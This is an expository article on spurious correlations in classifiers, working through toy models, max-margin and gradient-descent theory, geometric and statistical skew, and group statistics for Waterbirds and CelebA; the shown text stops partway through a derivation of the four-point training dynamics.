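# Toy models of spurious correlation and what they predict when the mix of subpopulations shifts

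## Spurious features, subpopulations and the two-feature model

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, can depend on such a link, and its accuracy then drops wherever the link weakens or reverses. The usual examples are photographs, in which the background is often correlated with the object.

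Some of the theory uses toy models, which are artificial datasets with so few features that one can work out by hand which classifier training will produce. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, built such models to find out why ordinary training makes classifiers depend on spurious features even when a perfect rule is easy to learn. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, adapted one of these models to study whether one can predict a classifier's accuracy after the spurious correlation has changed.

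### Cows, camels and four groups

The standard example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, opens with a version in which most photographs of cows are taken in green pastures and most photographs of camels in deserts. A neural network trained on these pictures reaches a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. This is a thought experiment with no measurements, but the toy models copy its structure closely.

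The background agrees with the label in the majority group (cows on grass and camels on sand) and disagrees with it in the minority group (cows on sand and camels on grass). Nagarajan's slides, also titled *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show the training data as 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass.

The source is the distribution the training data come from, and the target is the distribution the classifier is later used on. The share of majority-group examples is p in the source and p' in the target. In the slides, p is 0.9. If the target consists of photographs from another country, where farmers graze cattle on drier land, p' might be 0.6. Such a change in the proportions of the groups is called a subpopulation shift.

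The animal's shape is the invariant feature, x_inv, because its relation to the label is the same in source and target. The background is the spurious feature, x_sp, because its correlation with the label in the source may change. Nagarajan and colleagues define the distinction precisely using a set of domains, which are all the distributions the classifier might be applied to. The invariant features are those used by the classifier with the smallest error in its worst domain, and the rest are spurious. A feature is therefore spurious only relative to a set of possible domains. If cows stood on grass in nine pictures out of ten in every domain, the background would be a good clue to the label.

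### Linear classifiers, margins and training

Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A linear classifier computes a score

h(x) = w_inv · x_inv + w_sp · x_sp + b

and answers "cow" when the score is positive and "camel" when it is negative. The numbers w_inv and w_sp are the weights on the two features, and b is a constant offset. If one plots each example as a point, with x_inv on the horizontal axis and x_sp on the vertical one, the points with score zero form a straight line, the decision boundary. A vertical boundary means that only the animal counts. The more the boundary tilts, the more the background counts.

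In these models x_sp takes only the values +B and −B, so the relative weight β = w_sp · B / w_inv measures how much the model relies on the shortcut. The background has no effect on the score when β = 0 and moves it as much as an animal feature of size 1 when β = 1.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), or ordinary training, looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss over all training examples, regardless of which group each example belongs to. The loss is a penalty for a bad score. Two common choices are the exponential loss, exp(−y·h(x)), and the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·h(x))). Both approach zero but never reach it as the score moves further to the correct side. Gradient descent lowers the average loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest.

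If a classifier puts every training example on the correct side of its boundary, its margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The max-margin classifier is the linear classifier with the largest margin. It is easier to calculate by minimizing the norm of the weights, or equivalently w_inv² + w_sp², among all weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This gives the same classifier because an example with a score of exactly 1 lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so a smaller norm means a wider margin.

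Once gradient descent has found a straight boundary that separates the classes without error, it can still lower the loss by making all the weights larger. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can converge. Soudry and colleagues, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, proved in 2018 that under certain conditions this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. ERM with these losses would therefore end up at the max-margin classifier if it ran forever, though real training stops earlier.

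### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two real image datasets, each with four groups, serve as standard tests, and *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gave both their present form. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, puffins and mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have the matching background. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on land and on water, so that there are enough pictures to measure performance reliably on the combinations that are rare in training.

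CelebA is a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. The task here is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the spurious feature is gender. The correlation between hair color and gender occurs naturally in the collection. The group counts below come from *SAGE* (2026), a paper on one remedy for spurious correlations.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
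| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% |

Waterbirds matches the cow and camel pattern well, with p = 0.95 for both kinds of bird. CelebA matches it only in part, so a model with a single p for both labels describes CelebA less accurately than Waterbirds. About 94% of the blond people in CelebA's training set are women, but the dark-haired people are split almost evenly, with 52% women and 48% men. If "woman" counts as agreeing with "blond" and "man" as agreeing with "dark", only 55% of the images are in the majority group, and the largest of the four combinations, dark-haired women, is in the minority. *SAGE* therefore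 marks only blond men as a minority.

On both datasets, ERM shows the failure that the toy models have to explain. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, until it correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its lowest accuracy on any group, was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where random guessing would give 50%. Because the Waterbirds test set is balanced, Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their shares in the training set to compute the average. The 97.3% therefore describes a target with the same mix as the source, and would be lower for a more even mix.

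### Five constraints that make a task easy

This is unsurprising if the shortcut carries information that the rest of the picture lacks, as several earlier theories assumed. In their models, both features predict the label imperfectly, and the most accurate classifier for the source has to combine them. Other theories assumed that both features predict the label perfectly but that the spurious one is simpler, so training finds it sooner. Nagarajan and colleagues accept these explanations for the cases those theories describe, but point out that networks rely on backgrounds even though an animal's shape is enough to tell a cow from a camel.

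To look for causes of failure beyond the familiar explanations, they define a class of easy-to-learn tasks by five constraints, each of which rules out a particular way of failing.

1. *The invariant feature is fully predictive.* In every domain, the best classifier, which uses only x_inv, makes no errors. The background then has nothing to add. Noise in the invariant feature can no longer be the reason for relying on it.

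2. *The invariant feature has the same distribution in every domain.* The animals in the target are no harder to recognise than those in the source. Without this constraint accuracy could fall because, say, a bush half hides every animal in the target, which has nothing to do with the background.

3. *Given the label, the two features are independent.* Once one knows that a picture shows a camel, the background gives no further information about that camel's exact shape. This excludes sources in which shape and background fit together in some neat pattern that a classifier can exploit and that the target then breaks.

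4. *The spurious feature takes only two values in the source, −B and +B.* Here B is a positive number that sets the scale of the feature. The constraint excludes a crowd of weak spurious features that together give the label away, and also continuous features constructed with care so as to mislead.

5. *The features are not mixed together.* The input is simply the pair (x_inv, x_sp), so a classifier can put weight on one and none on the other. Failure can no longer come from an encoding in which the animal and the background are hard to pull apart. (A rotation of the input would do no harm, because the training methods in question give equivalent results under any rotation.)

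The invariant feature may itself consist of many numbers, as it does for an image. The models below use one.

The constraints also mean that only the frequency of each background for each animal can differ between source and target. Because x_inv fully determines the label and has the same distribution everywhere, the proportion of cows to camels and the distribution of shapes within each kind of animal are the same everywhere. Because the background is independent of the shape given the label, each animal's shapes also have the same distribution on grass as on sand. So if the target has the same two backgrounds as the source, every shift the constraints allow is a subpopulation shift, and the distribution within each group stays the same.

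Real data can violate the constraint on the distribution of x_inv. Breeds of cattle, for instance, differ from country to country. Nagarajan and colleagues concede that the constraint may look unrealistic, but answer that dropping it would only make failure easier to produce. They want to show that ERM fails even under favourable conditions, and an idealised task is the stronger test of that. It is less useful for working out how much of the failure on a real dataset comes from the causes they isolate, since real data can violate several constraints at once. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also gives results for a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so the bird may not fully predict the label in the original dataset.

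A classifier can still fail on a task that meets all five constraints. Nagarajan and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, put the first five digits in one class and the other five in the second, and added to each image a two-valued number representing a background colour. Within each class, they set the colour independently of the digit, so the task meets the constraints. For the test they reversed the correlation completely. As the share p in the source rose from 0.5 to 1, the test accuracy of a max-margin classifier declined steadily.

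### The four-point dataset

We can work out the failure by hand in a minimal version of such a task, with just two features, x_inv and x_sp. Let x_inv equal the label y, so that every cow has x_inv = +1 and every camel has x_inv = −1. Let x_sp agree with the label (x_sp = y·B) with probability p and disagree (x_sp = −y·B) otherwise, where 0.5 ≤ p < 1. Every data point then lies at one of the four corners of a rectangle.

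| Group | x_inv | x_sp | Share of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass (majority) | +1 | +B | p/2 |
| Cows on sand (minority) | +1 | −B | (1 − p)/2 |
| Camels on sand (majority) | −1 | −B | p/2 |
| Camels on grass (minority) | −1 | +B | (1 − p)/2 |

(The shares assume equal numbers of cows and camels.)

The cows occupy the two right-hand corners and the camels the two left-hand ones. The max-margin boundary runs down the middle of the widest straight strip that fits between the classes. Here that strip spans the full width of the rectangle, from −1 to +1, so the boundary is vertical and lies at a distance of 1 from every corner. Any tilt moves the boundary away from the two majority corners and towards the two minority corners. With B = 1, a tilt that corresponds to β = 0.2 increases the distance to the majority corners from 1 to about 1.18 but reduces the distance to the minority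 corners to about 0.78. The margin is the distance to the nearest corner, so it falls from 1 to about 0.78.

The algebra gives the same answer for any B. The max-margin classifier must give each of the four points a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

- cows on grass: w_inv + B·w_sp + b ≥ 1
- cows on sand: w_inv − B·w_sp + b ≥ 1
- camels on sand: w_inv + B·w_sp − b ≥ 1
- camels on grass: w_inv − B·w_sp − b ≥ 1

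Adding the two majority conditions cancels b and leaves w_inv + B·w_sp ≥ 1. Adding the two minority conditions leaves w_inv − B·w_sp ≥ 1. Both hold only if

w_inv ≥ 1 + B·|w_sp|.

So any nonzero weight on the background, positive or negative, requires a larger weight on the animal. The squared norm w_inv² + w_sp² is therefore smallest when w_sp = 0 and w_inv = 1, which requires b = 0. The relative weight β is then exactly zero.

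The max-margin classifier depends on where the training points lie, not on how many lie there, so the boundary is the same whether the share p is 0.99 or 0.5. One minority example is enough to give this boundary. Suppose the training set has a million pictures, of which one shows a cow on sand and none shows a camel on grass. All the camels then sit at the lower left corner and the nearest cow at the lower right, so the widest strip between the classes is still vertical. Nagarajan says in his slides that the classifier does not use the background as long as the minority is not empty.

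At p = 1 the minority is empty, and the solution jumps. Only two opposite corners remain, and the widest strip between them is perpendicular to the diagonal that joins them. For B = 1, the weights on animal and background are both one half, so β = 1. A cow on sand in the target would then get a score of zero, which is on the boundary.

The four-point dataset has the two animals, two backgrounds, large majority, small minority and strong correlation that seemed to matter in the cow and camel story, but it doesn't reproduce the failure. The max-margin classifier on four points needs only one exception to ignore the background completely, while a real network whose training set includes 56 waterbirds on land still misclassifies many such birds. Nagarajan and colleagues find two explanations for this difference. Real examples spread out along the invariant feature in a way that four points cannot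 represent, and training stops after a finite time.

### The version with a spread of distances

A second drawback of the four-point dataset is that every animal is equally easy to recognise, so a classifier with b = 0 gets the minority group either all right or all wrong. A minority example's score, where positive means correct, is w_inv·(1 − β). With β = 0.5 the classifier relies heavily on the background and still makes no errors, but once β exceeds 1 it misclassifies the entire minority group. Such a classifier cannot reproduce a result like the 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where some members of the worst group are classified correctly and others are not.

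Garg and colleagues use a version that repairs this. It has the same two features, but x_inv now varies from example to example:

- for y = +1, x_inv is uniform between γ and c;
- for y = −1, x_inv is uniform between −c and −γ;
- x_sp is +1 or −1, and agrees with the label with probability p in the source, where p lies between 0.5 and 1.

The two labels are equally common. The distance of x_inv from zero measures how clearly the animal's shape shows, from barely enough to decide the label at γ to clearest at c. Since γ is greater than zero, no cow falls on the camels' side, and the rule "cow if x_inv is positive" is perfect in the source and in every target. The model satisfies all five constraints. Garg and colleagues consider linear classifiers that have no offset and use a sigmoid function to turn the score into a confidence between 0 and 1.

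The target differs from the source only in the share of majority-group examples, which changes from p to p', where p' can be anything from 0 to 1. The distribution of x_inv within each group stays the same. At p' = 0.5 the background carries no information about the animal, and at p' = 0 the correlation is fully reversed, with every cow on sand and every camel on grass. A fixed classifier's minority error, the fraction of minority-group examples it gets wrong, can now take any value between 0 and 1, because relying on the background causes errors first on the examples with x_inv closest to zero.

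An example of the model uses γ = 0.1, c = 1, B = 1 and p = 0.9. Garg and colleagues use the same value of γ in their illustration.

| Group | x_inv | x_sp | Share of the source | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass (majority) | 0.1 to 1 | +1 | 45% | p'/2 |
| Cows on sand (minority) | 0.1 to 1 | −1 | 5% | (1 − p')/2 |
| Camels on sand (majority) | −1 to −0.1 | −1 | 45% | p'/2 |
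| Camels on grass (minority) | −1 to −0.1 | +1 | 5% | (1 − p')/2 |

The average distance of x_inv from zero is 0.55, while the background always has size 1. The background is larger in magnitude than x_inv for nearly every example, but it is wrong for one in ten.

Garg and colleagues offer the model as a task simple enough to analyse and rich enough to show some of what deep networks do, not as a description of real image data. Its boldest simplification is to assume that nothing changes within a group, which may not hold in real shifts. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tests methods on a Waterbirds variant in which the mix of species within the minority group also changes. One method that had done slightly better than its rivals on the original data lost about 34.7% of its worst-group accuracy on this variant.

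Spreading out the distances does not by itself make the classifier rely on the background. If the source sample is large enough to fill every group right up to its edge, the examples that limit the margin are those at distance γ = 0.1. They again form a rectangle, with corners at x_inv = ±0.1 and x_sp = ±1. The earlier argument, with γ in place of 1, gives 0.1·w_inv ≥ 1 + |w_sp|, so the smallest weights are w_inv = 10 and w_sp = 0. Unlimited data and unlimited training therefore still produce the perfect rule at p = 0.9. Any reliance on the background in this model must come from a finite training set or finite training time.

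## Theory: reliance caused by a sparse minority group

In a finite training set, a group with few examples usually has its nearest example farther from the true boundary than a group with many. In the model with a spread of distances, the nearest of 900 majority examples typically lies about 0.101 from the boundary, while a single minority example may lie anywhere from 0.1 to 1 away. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew and prove that a large enough skew makes the max-margin classifier use the shortcut.

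### Why the shortcut allows smaller weights

A classifier that uses only the animal needs a weight of 1/x to give an example at distance x from zero the required score of 1. That weight is 10 for an example at 0.1 and only 1.11 for one at 0.9. Each new training example adds a condition, so the required norm can only stay the same or rise.

Let ‖w_all‖ be the smallest norm of a weight vector that uses only the invariant features and gives every training example a score of at least 1. Let ‖w_min‖ be the smallest norm when only the minority examples must reach that score. The minority group has far fewer examples, so ‖w_min‖ can be much smaller than ‖w_all‖. The gap between the two norms is called the geometric skew.

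A classifier can separate the training data using only the animal, with weights of norm ‖w_all‖. It can also put positive weight on the background, which raises the score of every majority example, even if its animal is unclear. That weight lowers the scores of the minority examples, so the classifier needs some weight on the animal to correct them. Correcting a small group takes little weight, so the combination can have a smaller norm than the animal alone. Both classifiers get every training example right, but the max-margin rule selects the one with the smaller norm.

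### The running example by hand

Suppose that in a sample from the running example (γ = 0.1, c = 1, B = 1) the nearest majority example lies at distance 0.1 and the nearest minority example at 0.9. Without an offset b, a camel on sand imposes the same condition as a cow on grass at the same distance. Two conditions then decide the result:

- nearest majority example: 0.1·w_inv + w_sp ≥ 1
- nearest minority example: 0.9·w_inv − w_sp ≥ 1

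Adding the majority and minority conditions gives w_inv ≥ 2. At w_inv = 2, the majority condition requires w_sp ≥ 0.8 and the minority condition requires w_sp ≤ 0.8, so the weights are (2, 0.8). Each unit increase in w_inv would allow w_sp to fall by only 0.1, so the norm would still rise.

The norm of these weights is √(2² + 0.8²) ≈ 2.15, compared with 10 for the classifier that uses only the animal, so the shortcut widens the margin from 0.1 to about 0.46. The relative weight is β = 0.8/2 = 0.4.

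A cow at distance 0.1 on grass scores 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. On sand, the same cow would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the classifier would label it a camel. A cow at distance 0.9 on sand still scores 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. The classifier misclassifies every minority example at a distance below 0.4. These examples make up a third of the minority group in the target, but the training set contains none of them, so the training error is zero and does not reveal the problem.

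The share p doesn't appear in this calculation. It matters only indirectly, by determining how many examples each group has and therefore how close the nearest one is likely to be. If the nearest minority example also lay at 0.1, the weights would be (10, 0) and reliance on the shortcut would disappear, as it does with unlimited data.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows more generally that, with a single invariant feature, the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature if and only if that feature meets a certain condition on the margin points of the purely invariant classifier. These points are the examples nearest to that classifier's boundary. In the running example, they are the examples at 0.1, which all belong to the majority group, so the background helps classify each one.

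### Bounds on the spurious weight

For tasks with many invariant features, one can rarely solve for the weights by hand. Nagarajan and colleagues instead bound the spurious weight using only the ratio of the two norms, r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖. Their Theorem 1, which they state informally, covers every easy-to-learn task with B = 1:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_sp ≤ 1/r − 1.

As the correlation in the source approaches 1, the minority group shrinks and r falls towards zero, so the lower bound on w_sp rises to about 1. As the correlation disappears, the minority group grows to the size of the majority group and r approaches 1, so the upper bound on w_sp falls to zero. This matches the digit task, where accuracy declined steadily as p rose.

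Theorem 3, the full version in their appendix, holds for any B and bounds the product B·w_sp. It adds a small term to the lower bound, which matters when the background feature has a tiny scale or when the invariant features already separate the data with a small weight norm. The lower bound requires the minority norm to be less than about half the norm needed for the majority group, and the upper bound requires it to be no larger than that norm. For the lower bound, the weights behind ‖w_min‖ must also classify all the other training examples correctly. This changes nothing in the running example.

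The proof of the lower bound first constructs a classifier that uses the shortcut and has a small norm. Let w_min be the invariant weights that give every minority example a score of at least 1 and every other example at least 0. The constructed classifier has invariant weights 2w_min and a spurious weight of 1/B. Each minority example scores at least 2 − 1 = 1, and each majority example at least 0 + 1 = 1. The norm of this classifier is √(4‖w_min‖² + 1/B²), and the max-margin classifier's norm cannot be larger.

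The next step shows that a classifier with little weight on the background needs a large norm. The background adds at most B·|w_sp| to any score. If this is less than 1, the invariant features must supply the remaining 1 − B·|w_sp| for every training example, which takes a norm of at least (1 − B·|w_sp|)·‖w_all‖. Combining the two steps gives

(1 − B·|w_sp|)·‖w_all‖ ≤ √(4‖w_min‖² + 1/B²),

and therefore

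B·|w_sp| ≥ 1 − 2√(r² + 1/(4B²‖w_all‖²)).

Nagarajan and colleagues show that w_sp is positive by repeating the second step for the majority group alone. A negative weight would lower the scores of the majority examples, and correcting so many examples would require too large a norm.

This last inequality has r² under the root, whereas both versions of the theorem have r. Since the ratio r is less than 1, r² is smaller than r, so the theorem is still correct, but its proof gives a tighter bound.

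In the running example, ‖w_min‖ = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 and ‖w_all‖ = 10, so r = 1/9. The constructed classifier has weights (2.22, 1) and a norm of 2.44. The best classifier has a slightly smaller norm, 2.15, because the animal contributes 0.2 to the score of the nearest majority example, so the background needs to add only 0.8. The theorem as stated gives w_sp ≥ 0.33 and the inequality from the proof gives w_sp ≥ 0.76, while the true value is 0.8.

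**The upper bound** on B·|w_sp| comes from bounding the norm of the max-margin classifier from below and above. Whatever its sign, the spurious weight lowers the scores of one of the two groups by B·|w_sp|, so the invariant features must give that group scores of at least 1 + B·|w_sp|. This takes a norm of at least (1 + B·|w_sp|)·‖w_min‖, because the minority group can be separated with a smaller norm than the majority group. The norm is also at most ‖w_all‖, because the purely invariant classifier is always available. Combining the two bounds gives B·|w_sp| ≤ 1/r − 1.

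For the running example, this gives an upper bound of 8, ten times the true weight. Nagarajan and colleagues write that they did not aim for tight bounds and could have improved the proof in many places. One simple improvement is to replace ‖w_all‖ = 10 with 2.44, the norm of the classifier constructed for the lower bound, which gives w_sp ≤ 2.44/1.11 − 1 ≈ 1.19. With this change, the proof places the weight between 0.76 and 1.19.

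With a single invariant feature and B = 1, one can also solve for the weight exactly. If the nearest majority example lies at distance a and the nearest minority example at a larger distance m, the two conditions give

w_inv = 2/(m + a), w_sp = (m − a)/(m + a), β = (m − a)/2.

Since r = a/m here, the exact spurious weight is (1 − r)/(1 + r). The table compares it with the bounds, leaving out the small extra term.

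| Norm ratio r | Lower bound as stated | Lower bound from the proof | Exact weight | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The stated lower bound gives no information once the minority norm reaches a quarter of the full norm, but the version from the proof remains useful up to a half. The upper bound is informative mainly when the skew is small. It supports the claim that, without a geometric skew, the max-margin classifier does not use the shortcut.

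### How many minority examples remove the errors

The exact solution makes it easy to test how long the effect lasts as data accumulate. In the two-feature model, β is half the gap between the nearest minority distance and the nearest majority distance. The classifier misclassifies minority examples at distances below β, and no example has a distance below γ = 0.1. It therefore makes errors only when β > 0.1, which means the gap must exceed 0.2.

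Suppose the majority group is large enough to have an example at almost exactly 0.1. The nearest minority example must then lie beyond 0.3. If the training set has k minority examples at uniformly distributed distances, the average distance of the nearest one is 0.1 + 0.9/(k + 1), and the probability that all of them lie beyond 0.3 is (7/9)^k.

| Minority examples | Average distance of the nearest | β at that distance | Chance of any errors in the target |
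|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.225 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.113 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.075 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.041 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.118 | 0.009 | under 0.001% |

The effect therefore usually requires about three minority examples or fewer, which at p = 0.9 means a source sample of about 30. The nearest minority distance of 0.9 in the worked example is unusual even for samples this small. A single minority example lies at least that far out with a probability of 11%, and two examples both do so with a probability of about 1%. In simulations by Garg and colleagues, the minority group's distance from the boundary is likewise well above γ in small samples and settles at γ = 0.1 as the sample grows.

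The Waterbirds training set has 240 minority images. With that many, the uniform two-feature model predicts almost no errors from geometric skew, yet networks trained on Waterbirds make many errors on the minority groups. If geometric skew contributes to those errors, it must do so because of something the two-feature model leaves out.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove their theorem, but its relevance to large real datasets depends on a pattern they observed and did not explain. When they fit a max-margin classifier to random features of handwritten digits or small photographs, its norm keeps rising as they add training examples. If this continues, fitting a minority group with a tenth of the data will keep requiring a smaller norm than fitting the whole dataset, however large the dataset becomes. They take the pattern as given and say in a footnote that they do not explain it. They suspect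 that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but leave the question to future work.

A norm that keeps rising with more data does not guarantee lasting errors. If γ = 0 in the running example, animals can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. With 900 majority and 100 minority examples, the nearest in each group are about 0.0011 and 0.0099 from the boundary, respectively. The spurious weight is again about 0.8, but β is only 0.004, so the classifier would misclassify about 0.4% of the minority group. With a hundred times as much data, the norms would be about a hundred times larger, and their ratio would still be about 1 to 9. The bounds on w_sp would therefore hardly change, but the minority error would fall to about 0.004%.

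The theorem bounds w_sp, which depends on the ratio of the two distances, but the errors depend on β, half their difference. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a spurious weight near 1 is dangerous because changing the background lowers a score by about 2, which turns a score of 1 into −1. This holds for examples with scores near 1, but in the two-feature model with γ = 0, most examples have much higher scores and would still be classified correctly. With many features, a max-margin classifier can leave much of the data with scores close to 1, and the same weight can then cause many more errors.

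### Tails of the distribution

The shape of the distribution might explain why the norms grow. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) studied this with extreme value theory, the branch of probability that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. They point out that Nagarajan and colleagues do not specify which distributions make the lower bound positive, and set out to supply conditions under which it is.

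In this model, the four groups have the same distribution around different centers. The animal determines the center's position along the first feature, and the background shifts the center by a distance ψ in either direction along the second. Unlike in the running example, both features vary continuously within each group. The outermost examples of each group determine the max-margin boundary, so the boundary depends on how much further the majority group spreads than the minority group.

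Values drawn from a uniform distribution are bounded. Once both groups are large, each has examples close to the limit, so the majority group no longer extends much further than the minority group. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier then converges to the one that uses only the invariant feature. Gaussian values are unbounded, and the largest of n standard Gaussian values is roughly √(2 ln n). This keeps growing with n, so a larger group extends further towards the decision boundary.

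They also prove that if the majority group reaches further than the minority group by at least 2ψ, plus small correction terms, the max-margin classifier converges to the one that training without the minority group would produce. The minority examples then lie so far behind the foremost majority examples that they no longer limit the margin. This is an extreme form of the geometric skew, and it can persist in arbitrarily large samples.

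However, the result requires the minority share to shrink as the sample grows. If the share stays at 10%, the gap between the two groups' reaches closes, although very slowly. The formula gives reaches of 3.69 and 3.03 standard deviations for 900 majority and 100 minority examples, a gap of 0.65. For 9 million and 1 million, the gap is 0.40. If ψ is also fixed, the theorem for the uniform case applies to Gaussian data as well. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoid this in their Gaussian example by letting the minority grow only as a power of the majority, such as its square root (a thousand minority examples for a million majority examples). They also move the group centers apart as the sample grows, because the two classes would otherwise overlap. For the square-root case, their conditions imply that the spurious weight is less than about 12% of the invariant weight.

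The gap closes slowly, which may still matter in practice because real datasets are finite. Chaudhuri and colleagues plotted the Waterbirds groups along the main directions of variation in a trained network's features and found that the distributions did not look uniform. This is weak support from real data, since a non-uniform distribution can still lack the tails that the theorem needs. The researchers claim only that the mechanism might contribute.

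### Fitting the minority group with noise

Another explanation starts from the number of features. In the four-point dataset, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds many coordinates of pure Gaussian noise to this dataset. If the noise coordinates count as part of the invariant input, the task meets all five constraints of an easy-to-learn task.

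A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with 300 features, B = 10 and a majority share of 90% classified all the training examples correctly. On test data where the majority share was 10%, its overall accuracy was below 40%, with about 90% on the majority group and 30% on the minority group. A model that gave more weight to the invariant feature than to the shortcut would have reached at least 50% on both groups.

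The noise lets the classifier memorize the minority examples. Each example has its own noise vector, and in high dimensions these vectors are nearly perpendicular. If the weights on the d noise coordinates are the sum of the k minority training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, they move the score of each of those examples toward its correct label by about d. They change the score of any other example only randomly, by an amount that grows with √d. A small multiple of these weights can therefore correct the minority training examples without disturbing the majority, but it doesn't help with new minority examples, because their noise is different.

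This also gives one reason for norms to grow. The sum of k nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d has length √(kd). This sum raises each score by about d, so raising the scores by 1 takes a norm of about √(k/d). Memorizing more examples thus takes larger weights, and a small minority group can be memorized with small ones. No example has to be rarer or harder than the others, as Nagarajan and colleagues suspected.

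Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier has β > 1 with high probability if the minority makes up less than a tenth of a sufficiently large training set of n examples, d is at least a constant times k·ln(3n), and B exceeds a constant times √(d/k). When β > 1, accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. They stress that this can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

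Like the theorem for Gaussian tails, their theorem guarantees a lasting effect only under limited conditions. If the number of features stays fixed while the minority group grows, the condition on d eventually fails. If the number of features grows in proportion to the training set, the condition still requires the minority share to fall roughly as 1/ln(n). Neither theorem therefore guarantees reliance on the shortcut when p and the number of features are fixed and the amount of data grows without limit. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so reliance may persist outside them, as it did in the experiment after 50,000 passes through the data.

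### The scale of the background feature

The condition on B arises because a feature with a large scale needs only a small weight to change the score. In the two-feature example, increasing B raises β only up to B = 0.2. Below that value, β equals B²/0.1, which gives 0.1 at B = 0.1. Above it, β stays at 0.4 because the nearest minority example prevents any further tilt. When the classifier can memorize minority examples through noise, they no longer limit it in this way, and a larger B can increase its reliance further.

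*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of scale in general terms by rewriting the squared norm in coordinates that all have a variance of 1. In these coordinates, the squared weight on each direction is divided by that direction's variance in the original data, so using a high-variance direction adds little to the norm. If the background is such a direction, minimizing the norm favors it even when the invariant feature separates the classes.

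To test this, they simulated 1,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority group, with a background feature five times the scale of the invariant one and a varying number of noise coordinates. Accuracy on a target with equal groups fell as they added noise coordinates. They then whitened the data, rescaling and decorrelating the features so that every direction had the same variance. After whitening, accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. For very large samples with more noise coordinates than examples, their formula for the weights after whitening gives β ≈ 0.02 at the simulation's settings, regardless of the background's original scale.

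## Theory: reliance left over from unfinished training

The four-point dataset has no geometric skew, and its max-margin classifier ignores the background for every p below 1. Nagarajan and colleagues nevertheless found that gradient descent produces a classifier that uses the background. They trained on 2,048 examples with B = 1, the logistic loss and a step size of 0.001, and tracked how much of the weight vector lay on the background. In theory this amount must fall to zero, but even after long training it seemed to level off, at a higher value for larger p.

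The cause of this leftover reliance on the shortcut has been called a statistical skew. Because the majority group outnumbers the minority group, the first steps of training push the classifier towards the shortcut, and later steps undo this very slowly.

### The first steps

Suppose training starts with all weights at zero. Every score is then zero, and every example has the same loss. Under the exponential loss, each example pulls the weights in the direction of its features times its label, with a strength of exp(−y·h(x)), which is 1 for all of them at the start. The first step therefore follows the average of these directions. For the animal the average is 1. For the background it is

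p·B − (1 − p)·B = (2p − 1)·B.

With p = 0.9 and B = 1, the weights move in the direction (1, 0.8), so β starts at 0.8. With equal groups, the background's average is zero, so the classifier never starts to use it.

After the first step, majority examples have higher scores than minority examples. Each minority example then contributes a larger gradient than each majority example, which tends to reduce reliance on the shortcut. But all the gradients shrink as the scores grow. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that even if later gradients eventually remove the reliance, they take exponentially long to do so.

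### The exact solution for four points

For B = 1 one can solve the training process exactly, which shows what happens to the spurious weight. The average exponential loss is

L = p·exp(−(w_inv + w_sp)) + (1 − p)·exp(−(w_inv − w_sp)).

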